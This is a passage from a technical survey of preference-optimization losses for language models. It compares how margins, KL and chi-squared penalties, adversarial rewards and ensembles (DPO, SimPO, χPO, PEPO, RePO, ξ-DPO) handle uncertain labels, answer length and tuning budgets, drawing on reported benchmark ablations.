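| Method | Score, 500 test prompts | Score, 50 most uncertain prompts |
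|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| Plain DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Offset u_w − u_l | −0.015 to 0.021 | −0.300 to −0.086 |
| Offset u_w + u_l | 0.028 to 0.042 | −0.559 to −0.289 |
| Multiplication | 0.056 to 0.099 | −0.222 to −0.069 |

For comparison, the dataset's chosen answers scored 0.306 and its rejected answers −0.151. Over all prompts, the lower-confidence-bound offset did about as well as plain DPO, and multiplication did better at every strength.

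The evidence is weak for two reasons. Houliston and colleagues report average uncertainties for chosen and rejected answers that agree to nine decimal places, apparently because they computed both from probabilities that add up to one in each pair. If training used the same uncertainties, u_w − u_l was almost exactly zero throughout, and the experiment didn't really test the offset. The reward models were also inaccurate, ranking only 67% of test pairs correctly. When asked which herbs cure cancer, one penalized model listed "Lampshade" among the herbal supplements. That answer scored 3.1, while the dataset's sensible advice against using herbs scored 0.65.

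### Penalties for poorly covered answers

Another approach is to measure how well the data cover an answer instead of estimating the answer's uncertainty directly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that DPO's KL penalty should account for coverage but is too weak. They measure coverage by averaging π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers a model π writes, and a high value means poor coverage.

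Suppose a model always gives an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time. The average ratio is 100 and the KL divergence is 4.6. If the reference model gives the answer 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 10,000 and the divergence is 9.2. If the reference model wrote the training data, the second answer appears in it a hundredth as often as the first, so the typical error in its estimated reward is about ten times larger. The square root of the ratio also grows tenfold, while the KL divergence only doubles.

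Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) adds this average ratio to the penalty in the RLHF objective. The ratio equals the chi-squared divergence, up to a constant and a scale factor. In the loss, the change is small. With z for π(y)/π_ref(y), χPO replaces DPO's log z with z + log z, which gives

−log σ(g + β(z_w − z_l)),

apart from a cap on the size of the expression inside the sigmoid. This has the form of the lower-confidence-bound loss with u = βz, so the penalty on an answer grows as the model moves beyond what the data cover. Unlike a fixed offset, z depends on the weights in training and contributes its own gradient.

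The extra term limits how much training can raise a rare answer's probability. With β = 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1, training with the KL penalty alone can multiply an answer's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling. Under χPO, the factor is about 8.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of n pairs and a single prompt. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe answer with a reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrongly which one is good. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO's formula puts 96% of the probability on the bad answer. The formula for χPO puts about 0.5% on the bad answer and 99% on the safe one. Raising β protects DPO from this error but also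 keeps it from favouring the safe answer enough.

The general guarantee limits how far the trained model's average reward can fall below any other model's. Up to some further factors, the shortfall is at most e^(2R) · √(C/n), where R is the largest possible reward and C is the other model's average ratio. So χPO should do nearly as well as any model that the data cover well. For DPO, C has to be the largest ratio of any model that training could reach, including models that favour answers the data barely contain. The best β for χPO depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. With a default β, the bound grows with C instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues also prove that no offline method can have this kind of guarantee for preferences that don't come from underlying scores.

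In their experiment, they trained a model with one billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

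With the usual settings in the first row, the results for χPO and DPO are within each other's error. A low β or too much training does less damage with χPO than with DPO. However, χPO penalizes movement more than DPO at the same β, so the comparison within a row partly reflects the strength of the penalty, not only its shape.

### Distance from the reference is not coverage

All of this assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the dataset. When developers use answers from other models, as they often do, an answer can be common under the reference model but rare in the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that staying close to the reference model doesn't provide enough pessimism in that case.

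In one example, a reference model gives each of three answers equally often. The data contain many comparisons involving a good answer and very few involving a poor one. If the good answer's reward is higher by 1, the poor answer has a 27% chance of winning a single comparison between them. When it wins, the loss widens the gap in its favour, and the KL penalty does little to prevent this because the reference model already gives that answer a third of the time.

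Rashidinejad and Tian prove that for every dataset size there are cases like this in which training fails with a probability of at least 10%. Failure means the trained model's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is more than 0.15 below that of the best available model. The result covers DPO, IPO, χPO with β up to 1/3, and SimPO with any value of its margin. It doesn't contradict the guarantee for χPO, which applies only when the data come from the reference model. The SimPO result is the most damaging to the view that a margin is hidden pessimism, because pessimism should prevent this kind of failure and no constant margin does.

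The opposite mistake can occur when a good answer loses its only comparison by chance. Training then lowers that answer's probability, even if the starting model was already the best one available. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the same methods are vulnerable to this mistake. Ordinary pessimism does not prevent it, because it guarantees only that the trained model will match the best model that the data cover well.

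### Assuming the worst about the reward

A third way to be pessimistic is to consider every reward function that fits the labels reasonably well and prepare for the least favourable one. The case for doing this is clearest for answers outside the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* with three possible answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset has a single pair, in which *a* beats *b*. DPO's loss approaches its minimum whenever the probability of *b* approaches zero, as long as *a* keeps some probability. A model that gives *a* and *c* equally often therefore has the same loss as one that always gives *a*.

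A margin doesn't help here, because the shifted loss −log σ(g − m) also depends only on the ratio of a to b and so doesn't penalize c.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model against an adversary. The adversary picks a reward function that explains the labels well but gives the model's answers low scores compared with those of some baseline, such as the chosen answers in the data. The model then maximizes its score under that worst case. The adversary can lower the reward for answers like c without contradicting the labels, but it can't do this for well-covered answers.

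In this form the contest would be impractical to run, but it reduces to a simple loss. If the adversary moves first, the model's best reply is the usual formula, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting this reply leaves the DPO loss plus

ηβ · (−log π(y_base)),

where y_base is an answer from the baseline and η sets the strength of the adversary. With the chosen answers as the baseline, the extra term is an ordinary supervised loss that keeps their probability high. In the example, it moves all the probability to a. The recommended η is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, so the pessimism fades as data accumulate.

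SLiC-HF has both a constant margin and a supervised term of this kind, but only the supervised term has a pessimistic derivation. VPO's offline form adds a related term.

The derivation depends on swapping the order of the two players' moves. Liu and colleagues prove that this is valid if the set of possible reward functions is convex or has a similar property. Huang and colleagues object that the rewards implied by real language models don't meet this condition, and prove that the guarantee can fail without it. The supervised loss may still help in practice, but even when the theory holds, if each prompt has only one pair, it raises the probability of every chosen answer, including those that won by luck.

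Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, apply the worst-case idea to an explicit set of reward models. The basic form of their method uses a single reward model r and trains the language model to reproduce its score differences, with the loss

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − g)²,

where g is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The target is finite, so the gap stops growing even when each pair has only one label.

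The pessimistic form maximizes the smallest improvement over the reference model measured by any reward model in the set. Each reward model has its own best language model, and Fisch and colleagues prove that the pessimistic solution is the one closest to the reference, as measured by the KL divergence from the reference to the trained model. In practice, they match the reward model that is easiest to reproduce on each batch and add this divergence as a penalty. Adding the same penalty to plain DPO is equivalent, up to a constant, to adding a supervised loss on answers from the reference model. This is Liu and colleagues' method with a different baseline.

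To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues built sets of 30,000 summary pairs in which the share of labels favouring the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80%. They trained five reward models, each on a subset with a different length bias. For the final evaluation, they used a separate reward model that tended to favour longer summaries.

When no more than half of the labels favoured the longer summary, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models was generally best. A single reward model worked best when more than 60% of the labels favoured the longer summary. DPO with only the added penalty did no better than the distillation methods, so most of the gain seems to come from the reward models' finite targets. A set of checkpoints from a single training run gave no gain, whereas the reward models in the successful set varied in the bias that the experiment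 introduced.

The gain was small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias. The version with five reward models beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO did so in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the five-model version won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

### An ensemble without knowledge of the data's source

PEPO, the 2026 method from Barla and colleagues, needs neither a reward model nor information about which model wrote the data. It consists of a left shift λ and a rule for combining the models it trains on separate parts of the data. To generate text, it corrects the models' probabilities to put them on a common scale, gives each answer the lowest of its corrected values, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

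For example, suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The lower probability for each answer is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, which rescale to 20%, 60% and 20%. The second answer ends up most likely because both models give it at least 0.3, while each model's top answer gets only 0.1 from the other model.

In the theory, λ also depends on the amount of data. It is the log-odds of an answer's observed win rate minus the log-odds after adding two imaginary losses. An answer that won 3 of 4 comparisons gets a λ of 1.10, while one that won 300 of 400 gets 0.02. The left shift therefore shrinks as evidence accumulates, as pessimism about the winning answer requires. But the formula gives infinity for an answer that won all of its comparisons, which is usual when each pair has one label. In their experiments, Barla and colleagues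 instead tune λ by hand and report that its value made little difference. The pessimism in the working system therefore comes mainly from taking the lowest probability rather than from λ.

The training data was UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models, including GPT-4. This mix of sources breaks the assumptions behind both χPO and DPO with a supervised loss. The table shows how often answers from each method's best checkpoint beat the starting model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

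| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is clear. But ensembles tend to reduce noise, so pessimism may not account for all of the lead. Plain DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off when it used three models for Llama and two for Mistral. Adding more models worsened Mistral's results because each model then learned from fewer pairs.

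PEPO's guarantee, like that of χPO, depends only on how well the data cover the comparison model, and doesn't require the developer to know that coverage in advance. But the proof treats every possible answer as a separate item with no similarity to the others. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the theorem would require more than 7,000 models in the ensemble, and the number of pairs would have to grow with the square of the number of possible answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence for PEPO on real text than the theorem is.

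The method also has practical drawbacks. The exact procedure draws an answer from one of the models and keeps it only some of the time, about half in the example above, and it takes longer when the models disagree. Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the models token by token. Both versions are sampling procedures rather than a single set of weights, so a developer can't easily train them further.

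### Label smoothing in conservative DPO

Conservative DPO, despite its name, uses no measure of uncertainty. It applies label smoothing with an assumed error rate ε, and its loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g).

The smoothed loss equals −log σ(g) + εg, so smoothing adds a term that pushes every gap down equally. With ε = 0.1, the best gap for a pair with a single certain label is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, whereas plain DPO would widen the gap without limit. At 75% agreement, the best gap is 0.85, compared with 1.10 under plain DPO.

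Smoothing thus limits how far the model moves, while a constant right shift makes it move further. The two can interfere when a developer smooths a loss that already contains a margin m. If the smoothing reverses the sign of everything inside the sigmoid, the best gap when the label is certain becomes m + 2.20, so each unit of margin widens the gap by one unit.

The method is conservative in the sense used here but not pessimistic, since ε is the same for an answer with one comparison and an answer with a thousand. It would be closer to pessimism if ε were larger for less reliable labels. Rashidinejad and Tian do something similar with labels that change during training, so that the gradient shrinks on pairs the method treats as unreliable. They combine this with a worst-case reward objective, and the full method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard.

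### A test for pessimism

These comparisons suggest asking whether a given margin grows when an answer is more uncertain or the data cover it poorly, and whether the margin lowers that answer's value relative to better-measured ones.

The second question is necessary because a margin can grow with uncertainty and still have the wrong effect. Houliston and colleagues point out that in older work on classification, a margin proportional to a cost strengthens the updates on high-cost examples. If the cost were uncertainty, such a right shift would make the model learn most from the least reliable pairs.

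| Method | Grows with uncertainty or poor coverage? | Lowers the value of uncertain answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant margin, as in SimPO | no | no |
| ODPO | no, unless the scores include uncertainty | no, with the same exception |
| γ-PO | no; it shrinks when the model's gap is small | no |
| Label smoothing | no | no; it shrinks all preferences |
| Uncertainty-penalized DPO | yes | yes, but only relative to the other answer in the pair |
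| χPO | yes, if the reference model wrote the data | yes |
| DPO with supervised loss | partly; the added term weakens as the dataset grows | yes, for answers outside the data |
| Pessimistic distillation | yes, if the reward models disagree where the data are weak | yes |
| PEPO | yes, through disagreement between its models | yes |

A constant margin fails both parts of the test. It is the same size for a familiar pair as for one unlike anything else in the data, and it favours whichever answer is labelled the winner.

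ODPO's margin depends on the difference between two outside scores, regardless of how reliable they are. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two answers, but the scoring model overrates one of them by 2. With the raw score difference and α = 0.5, the best gap is 1 in favour of the overrated answer, whereas plain DPO would learn no preference. The margin passes the scoring error on to the language model, which pessimism should prevent. The same loss can still be pessimistic with different scores, since ODPO becomes exactly the lower-confidence-bound loss if each answer's score is minus its uncertainty and α is 1.

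γ-PO comes closer, because it gives ambiguous pairs smaller margins and so limits the damage from doubtful labels. But it judges ambiguity by the model's own gap, which mixes two different things. A gap can be small because hundreds of comparisons show that two answers are about equally good, or because the model has learned almost nothing about them. A wide gap can likewise rest on a single unusual example, and γ-PO would give that pair one of its largest margins.

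## The view that the gains come from length handling and tuning

SimPO's constant margin fails the test for pessimism, yet SimPO beat DPO in most comparisons. A sceptic would attribute these gains to SimPO's other changes rather than to the margin. SimPO drops the reference model, divides each log probability by the answer's length, and has two parameters to tune where DPO has one.

### SimPO's lead and its ablation

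In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, so they are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

| Model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | R-DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | R-DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard |
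|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 8.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 17.2% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.1% | 33.8% |

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" tested which parts of SimPO mattered by removing length normalization and the margin, one at a time, in the two Mistral set-ups. MT-Bench has two columns because two versions of GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

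| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Base: SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Base: no length normalization | 11.9% | 13.2% | 9.4% | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Base: γ = 0 | 16.8% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Instruction-tuned: DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% | 6.3 | 7.6 |
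| Instruction-tuned: SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Instruction-tuned: no length normalization | 19.1% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Instruction-tuned: γ = 0 | 30.9% | 34.2% | 20.5% | 6.6 | 7.7 |

The methods score almost the same on MT-Bench. For the other measures, the next table shows how many points SimPO loses when each component is removed, and that loss as a share of SimPO's lead over DPO.

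| Model | Measure | SimPO's lead over DPO | Loss without length normalization | Loss with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | 6.4 | 9.6 (150%) | 4.7 (73%) |
| Base | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 8.3 | 7.6 (92%) | 6.5 (78%) |
| Base | Arena-Hard | 6.2 | 7.2 (116%) | 4.9 (79%) |
| Instruction-tuned | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | 5.3 | 13.0 (245%) | 1.2 (23%) |
| Instruction-tuned | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 9.9 | 15.1 (153%) | 0.6 (6%) |
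| Instruction-tuned | Arena-Hard | 4.7 | 4.7 (100%) | 0.5 (11%) |

The sceptic is mostly right about the instruction-tuned model, since SimPO keeps at least three quarters of its lead there without a margin. But the margin accounts for most of the lead on the base model by this measure.

The shares add up to far more than 100% in the base set-up because the components depend on each other. SimPO without length normalization also lacks the reference model, which partly corrects for length in DPO, so it usually does worse than DPO. Much of the gain from length normalization therefore comes from compensating for the missing reference model. Separating the effects fully would require testing all eight combinations of reference model, length normalization and margin, and this ablation covers four.

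How much removing length normalization hurts performance may also depend on tuning. In the AlphaDPO experiments, Wu and colleagues trained SimPO without it on the instruction-tuned Mistral model and got an adjusted win rate of 30.5%, far above the 19.1% in the ablation. The RePO paper, by Wu and colleagues, gives 30.2% for full SimPO on the same model. On those figures, length normalization does not raise the adjusted win rate, and it lowers the raw win rate from 38.2% to 32.1%.

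### How length enters the loss

An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, none of which can be positive, so longer answers usually have lower totals. If a model gives every token a log probability of −1, a 100-token answer totals −100 and a 200-token answer totals −200. The table shows the gradient weight at the start of training for four losses, with β = 0.1 and no constant margin.

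| Loss | Shorter answer chosen | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Total log probability, no reference model | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| Average log probability, no reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

When the loss uses total log probabilities and no reference model, pairs in which the shorter answer won have almost no effect on training. The other pairs make long answers more likely. Meng and colleagues observed that the model wrote long, repetitive text as a result, and that when the chosen answer was shorter than the rejected one, it often had a lower average log probability.

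They also measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability, which was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. But this correlation is a poor guide to how long a model's answers are. The Llama 3 models trained with DPO and SimPO wrote answers of almost the same length, averaging 1,837 and 1,825 characters.

DPO starts with equal weights, but a model trained with it can still learn to write long answers. Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of dialogue and of summaries. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the problem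 to DPO's optimization. It reduces the influence of length on the likelihood and reports better results with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, subtracts a length penalty αn from the reward in DPO's objective, where n is the number of tokens. As with any penalty on individual answers, the reward assumed to produce the labels then equals the implicit reward plus the penalty, plus a term that cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The sigmoid therefore contains g + α(n_w − n_l).

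This plus sign appears in the original paper and in Meng and colleagues' list of methods. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, describe R-DPO as subtracting αn from the model's implicit reward. Substituting that into the DPO loss gives g − α(n_w − n_l), which has the opposite sign.

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer an answer that is 100 tokens longer, and α is 0.01. The plus sign lowers the best gap in favour of the longer answer from 1.10 to 0.10, while the minus sign raises it to 2.10, turning the penalty into a bonus for length. The penalty needs to apply to the reward that training should maximize, not to the model's implicit reward.

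R-DPO's offset, like other offsets tied to the answer, has the same effect as tilting the reference model, in this case against long answers. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the tilt cuts an answer's relative probability by about 10% for each extra token.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the penalty brought answer lengths much closer to those of the starting model. At a given β, it made no statistically significant difference to win rates judged by GPT-4. But among models that wrote answers of similar length, penalized models with a small β beat unpenalized ones with β = 0.5 by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The penalized models had also moved further from the starting model, so controlling length is not just another way of limiting that movement.

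A constant margin has no such correction for length, and can make answers longer by amplifying a preference for long answers in the labels. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, tested this margin, γ, in a variant of SimPO with a differently shaped reward. Raising γ made the model's answers longer, even though the loss normalized for length.

### Adding the components to DPO

Zhao and colleagues instead started from DPO and added one component at a time. They trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on pairs of its own answers, built as in the SimPO experiments. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the change in win rate, averaged over both judges and over raw and length-adjusted scores.

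| Added component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Constant margin ("home advantage") | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Mixed reference | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Scaling by the uncertainty of the text | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Different sampling of the training pairs | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Supervised loss on chosen answers | – | −2.26 |

The constant margin did not help in either case, though its effect is small compared with the standard errors of about 0.8 points for adjusted scores and 1.5 for raw ones. Meng and colleagues also found that length normalization and a margin did not consistently improve DPO.

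This is good evidence against the idea that adding a margin automatically helps, but the test was slightly biased against it. Zhao and colleagues tuned β for DPO, then added the margin without retuning β. Near the reference model, a right shift weakens regularization much as lowering β does, so adding one at the best β should push training past its optimum. A joint search over β and the margin would show whether any benefit remains.

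The "mixed reference" also retains the margin. It keeps a fraction of the reference model's length-normalized margin and replaces the rest with a constant, and some mixtures beat both length-normalized DPO and SimPO. Zhao and colleagues interpret the constant as coming from an ideal reference model that favours every chosen answer equally, which has the problems described earlier for SimPO. The gain could come from the constant or from reducing the real reference model's weight, and the experiment does not separate the two.

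Their final method, RainbowPO, combines several components. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Step | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 2,169 |
| With length normalization | 44.3% | 1,942 |
| With the mixed reference | 47.5% | 1,890 |
| With a different learning-rate warm-up | 48.5% | 1,919 |
| With scaling by uncertainty | 51.7% | 1,878 |

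Length normalization added 2.4 points when it came first, but removing it from the finished method lowered the score by 6.0. The mixed reference added 3.2 points in sequence, but removing it lowered the score by only 1.1. The share of the gain due to length therefore depends on the order of the comparison. The warm-up change, which is not part of the loss, added about one point.

LMPO offers a second ablation, but length complicates its results. In *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) add two offsets to SimPO's length-normalized gap. One is a constant, log h, which plays the same role as γ. The other is λ times a standardized version of

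m = (1 − p_w)(1 − (p_w − p_l)⁵),

where p is the typical probability of a token in the answer, with a further correction for length. If p_w is 0.5 and p_l is 0.4, the fifth power is 0.00001, so m is almost exactly 1 − p_w. In practice, this margin is large when the chosen answer has a low probability. The length correction raises p for the longer answer in a pair, which gives longer chosen answers a smaller margin.

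Li and colleagues tested versions of LMPO on Arena-Hard with the base Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Win rate | 95% interval | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9% | 25.1–28.7% | 877 |
| LMPO | 30.1% | 27.7–32.4% | 1,114 |
| Third power instead of fifth | 29.3% | 27.4–31.7% | 903 |
| No length correction in m | 27.9% | 26.2–29.6% | 843 |
| Logarithm instead of fifth power | 27.9% | 25.9–30.1% | 770 |
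| Sigmoid instead of fifth power | 25.2% | 22.5–27.3% | 649 |
| No standardization of m | 22.5% | 20.0–25.0% | 630 |

Across the six versions of LMPO, scores never fell as answers got longer. Arena-Hard does not adjust for length, so the differences in the ablation may reflect verbosity. Li and colleagues suspect that a tokenizer fault caused LMPO's unusually long answers here. They did not remove the constant log h, so the results don't show how much it contributes.

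On AlpacaEval 2, with the base Mistral model, length has the opposite effect. Raising λ from 0.05 to 1 shortened the average answer from 1,751 to 1,351 and increased the adjusted win rate from 16.1% to 20.9%. The raw win rate barely changed, from 14.6% to 14.9%, so nearly all of the adjusted gain came from winning about as often with shorter answers.

### Tuning budgets

A method with more hyperparameters gets more chances to score well. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO) across a wide range of settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one set of safety and helpfulness data, tested it on another, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The table gives each method's best results and how they differ from DPO's.

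| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Average answer length | 119.8 tokens | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen answer | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Wins against the starting model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

The three methods performed similarly at their best settings. In direct comparisons, SimPO won 51.1% of the time against DPO and lost 47.5%, while LN-DPO and DPO were practically tied. But for each learning rate and number of passes over the data, Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, and only six values of β for LN-DPO and five for DPO. Even if every setting were equally good, chance variation in scores would put the best of 24 about 0.8 standard deviations above the best of five on average.

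But picking the best of many runs does not fully explain SimPO's advantage. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared settings at the 75th percentile instead of the best ones, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. The two length-normalized methods, SimPO and LN-DPO, also had better average scores across their settings than DPO. Since LN-DPO has no constant margin, this suggests that length normalization, rather than the margin, makes good settings easier to find.

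The KL figures also need correcting for length, because Ahrabian and colleagues add up the differences in log probability over each answer, so shorter answers tend to have lower totals. After dividing by average answer length, SimPO has about 3% more divergence per token than DPO, while LN-DPO still has about 12% less.

Other experiments with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B show how much the baseline can vary. The figures below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. PairRM and ArmoRM scored the answers used to build the training pairs, and ArmoRM is the stronger model.

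| Experiment | Scoring model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | PairRM | 40.3% | 44.7% | 4.4 |
| Gupta and colleagues | PairRM | 39.2% | 42.1% | 2.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ArmoRM | 47.2% | 51.7% | 4.5 |
| Wu and colleagues (RePO) | ArmoRM | 48.2% | 55.6% | 7.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, one pass | ArmoRM | 38.0% | 48.0% | 10.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, three passes, retuned | ArmoRM | 43.7% | 48.4% | 4.8 |

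SimPO leads in every row, so its advantage over DPO on this measure is probably real, but the size of that advantage is much less certain. With ArmoRM, DPO's score ranges from 38.0% to 48.2%, and that range is wider than SimPO's lead in any experiment. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, more training and further tuning halved SimPO's lead.

The gain on the base Mistral model, where the margin seemed most useful, is also fragile. When Li and colleagues tuned and retrained SimPO on that model themselves, it scored 17.7% instead of 21.5%. This reduces SimPO's lead over the original DPO result, which they did not rerun, from 6.4 points to 2.6. The margin accounted for 4.7 points in the original ablation.

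None of these experiments both gives DPO and SimPO the same number of tuning runs and removes the margin from SimPO. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the margin from the effect of the extra tuning that comes with it.

### A margin as a filter on training pairs

RePO and ξ-DPO suggest a different role for the margin, as a way of choosing which pairs to train on. RePO's 0-or-1 weights come from replacing SimPO's logistic loss with a hinge,

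max(0, γ − M),

where M is again the difference between the two answers' average log probabilities per token. This removes β and leaves γ as the only parameter in the loss, where it acts as a cut-off.

SimPO behaves more like RePO as β grows. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 1 to 10, with γ fixed in the same units as M, SimPO's scores improved, levelling off near RePO's. They then added the cut-off to DPO, keeping DPO's reference model and leaving out length normalization.

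| Model and benchmark | DPO | DPO with cut-off | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 48.2% | 50.3% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 35.2% | 38.2% | 33.6% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 70.4% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard | 58.8% | 64.2% | 57.8% | 59.1% |

DPO with the cut-off scores best in three of the four rows. So a constant can help DPO when it sets the point where training on a pair stops, even though the ordinary right shift did not help in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. This only partly supports the sceptic. The gain doesn't require length normalization, but it depends on a margin used as a stopping rule instead of a required lead.

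The best schedule for γ fits this explanation. It lowered γ gradually from 1.0 to 0.2 during training, which worked better than a fixed value. A high cut-off early in training lets most pairs contribute, and a lower one later removes those the model has already learned.

Wu and colleagues also argue that max(0, −x) is, up to scale, the closest convex function below the loss that counts ranking errors. This is correct for γ = 0. With a positive γ, the loss approximates a count of pairs whose lead is less than γ, including many that the model already ranks correctly. The argument therefore doesn't explain why a positive margin should help.

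In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (May 2026) examined why SimPO is hard to tune. They first found that β also filters pairs. Leaving γ aside, a pair's gradient has size β · σ(−βM). For a correctly ranked pair with M = 0.5, this is 0.38 when β = 5 and 0.07 when β = 10. For a misranked pair with M = −0.5, it rises from 4.6 to 9.9. Doubling β therefore raises the misranked pair's gradient from 12 times the correctly ranked pair's to 148 times.

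They also found that the effect of γ depends on the data. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs with small and large gaps and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Data | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Large gaps | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that data with small gaps need a small margin, but β also differs between the two rows. Dividing γ by β gives the loss's target lead in average log probability. This lead falls from 3 to 0.5 across the row for small gaps, and from 0.6 to 0.1 for large gaps. At a lead of 3, the typical token in the chosen answer is 20 times as likely as one in the rejected answer, so a collapse at γ = 6 is unsurprising. Repeating the test with equal values of γ/β would show how much the data matter.

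ξ-DPO avoids this problem by dividing the difference between the two average log probabilities by the absolute value of their sum. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels. If the averages are −0.8 and −1.2, the ratio is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. The loss is the squared distance to a target ratio ξ, with almost no penalty for exceeding it.

Fan and colleagues set ξ from the starting model's ratios on the training pairs. They use the 95th percentile for pairs chosen by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for pairs chosen by a weaker one. With the strong reward model, ξ was 0.35 for Llama 3. This value requires the chosen answer's average log probability to be about half as far below zero as the rejected answer's.

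| Model | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, weaker reward model | 43.8% | 47.1% |
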